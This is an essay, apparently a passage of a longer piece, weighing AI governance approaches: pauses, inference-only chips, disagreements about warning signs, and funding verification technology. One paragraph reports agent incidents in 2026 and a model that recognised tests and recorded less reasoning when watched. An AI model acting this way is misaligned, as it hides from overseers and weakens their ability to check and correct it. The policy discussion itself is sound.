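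Supporters of experimentation can reply that the wrong governance regime may also be irreversible. A worldwide halt would need powerful enforcers, and once governments had banned the relevant research, scientists might never discover that the danger was smaller than feared. People who fear extinction usually answer that oppressive governments eventually fall, whereas extinction is final. That answer is less reassuring if AI helps such governments stay in power. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even wider elites.

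Regimes also differ in how hard they are to undo. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause lasting perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. If the pause proved a mistake, factories could go back to making the old chips, at great expense. A government can therefore reduce the chance of a permanent error by choosing a pause that is easier to undo, though it can't eliminate the harm from delay.

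### Where the factual disagreement lies

Both sides accept that irreversible mistakes are worse than reversible ones. They part mainly over four questions about the world:

| Question | Those who would rely on trial and error | Those who want strict limits now |
|---|---|---|
| Will smaller failures give a warning before a disastrous one? | Yes, and people will react to them | Not reliably, because capable systems may hide |
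| How quickly do new abilities change the world? | Over decades, as people and organisations adapt | Perhaps within months |
| Can AI soon improve itself without people? | Not soon, or not in a way that causes a sudden jump | Quite possibly |
| Can governments enforce strict limits? | No, and attempts would concentrate power | Yes, if they start while training still needs many chips |

Kapoor and Narayanan think the accidents of 2026 support their view on warnings. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. But Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If that continues, future systems may show fewer warning signs as they become more dangerous.

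The evidence on speed is mixed. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* notes that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank still has no reliable chatbot. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported in late November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer code to 76,000. Computers can check a proof line by line, whereas a bank has to deal with customers, old software and the law.

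If AI research is like mathematics, AI could accelerate its own development before governments learn much from smaller accidents. If it is more like reforming a bank, governments will have longer to learn. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the normal technology view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August essay arguing from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are thin evidence, and the claim covers only current agents. In November, Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also might not.

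A government could prepare for this uncertainty by deciding in advance what evidence would change its policy. For example, it could rely on reporting and better defences until independent testers found that AI could carry out most of a research project unaided, and then require developers to slow down. This would work only if the testers had access to unreleased models and the government already had the power to order a slowdown. Someone who expects the jump to come without warning would want the slowdown now.

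### Whether to fund verification

People who disagree on all of this may still support the same next step, such as government funding for research on verification technology. This could include tamper-resistant chips that record how much computing a data centre has used, or methods for proving what a model was trained on without revealing confidential information.

Each approach offers a reason to fund this research. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the risk of disastrous failures of cooperation should make governments invest more in ways to cooperate, whatever they spend today. Rodriguez's diagnosis implies that companies can't safely slow down without knowing whether their rivals have done the same. Barrett's standard favours the research because governments would learn from it and could stop funding it if it failed. MIRI's draft treaty depends on inspectors being able to tell what is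 happening inside data centres, and the tools that let them do this would also make ControlAI's licences and Trager's certificates easier to enforce.

Supporters of resilience have the most reason to hesitate, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that monitoring data centres will remain practical. But they also want governments to reduce uncertainty and cooperate more internationally, and companies to control their agents better. They could support devices that let a company prove it had kept a dangerous test isolated from the internet. Unlike a duty to install the devices, a small research grant restricts nobody's freedom.

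An example with invented numbers shows how far the agreement extends. Suppose the research costs 1 unit and raises from 20 to 60 per cent the chance that a future agreement on AI works. A working agreement is worth 100 units, and abuse of the technology, for instance to spy on ordinary users, would do 30 units of harm. Let *w* be the chance that governments will want such an agreement in time and *h* the chance of abuse. The expected net value of the research is then 40*w* − 30*h* − 1.

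| View of the future | Chance governments want an agreement (*w*) | Chance of abuse (*h*) | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a catastrophe soon without limits | 30% | 5% | +9.5 |
| Expects AI to develop like earlier technologies | 10% | 5% | +1.5 |
| Expects the same, and distrusts governments | 10% | 15% | −1.5 |

The first two people should both support the research, although they disagree about the future of AI. The third should oppose it or ask for safeguards that make abuse less likely. With a 5 per cent chance of abuse, the research is worth funding if the chance that governments will want an agreement is above 6.25 per cent, so even someone who thinks a treaty unlikely might fund it.

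The time left before a possible catastrophe affects what kind of research to fund. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure chip monitoring would take three to seven years to develop, which is too late for anyone who expects a catastrophe in two. That person would prefer cruder monitoring that could be ready within months. A government unsure how much time it has could fund both, and train inspectors while engineers worked on the chips.

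Supporters would probably disagree again over how to use the results. An advocate of a halt would want data centres to report every large training run to an international authority, whereas an advocate of resilience might let each company decide which proofs to publish. Much of the engineering would be the same, but some designs would fix in advance how the results could be used. Holliday says that inference-only chips could be set up to run only approved models, which gives great power to whoever approves them. Before paying for such chips, a government could require a design in which no company or state can grant or refuse approval alone.
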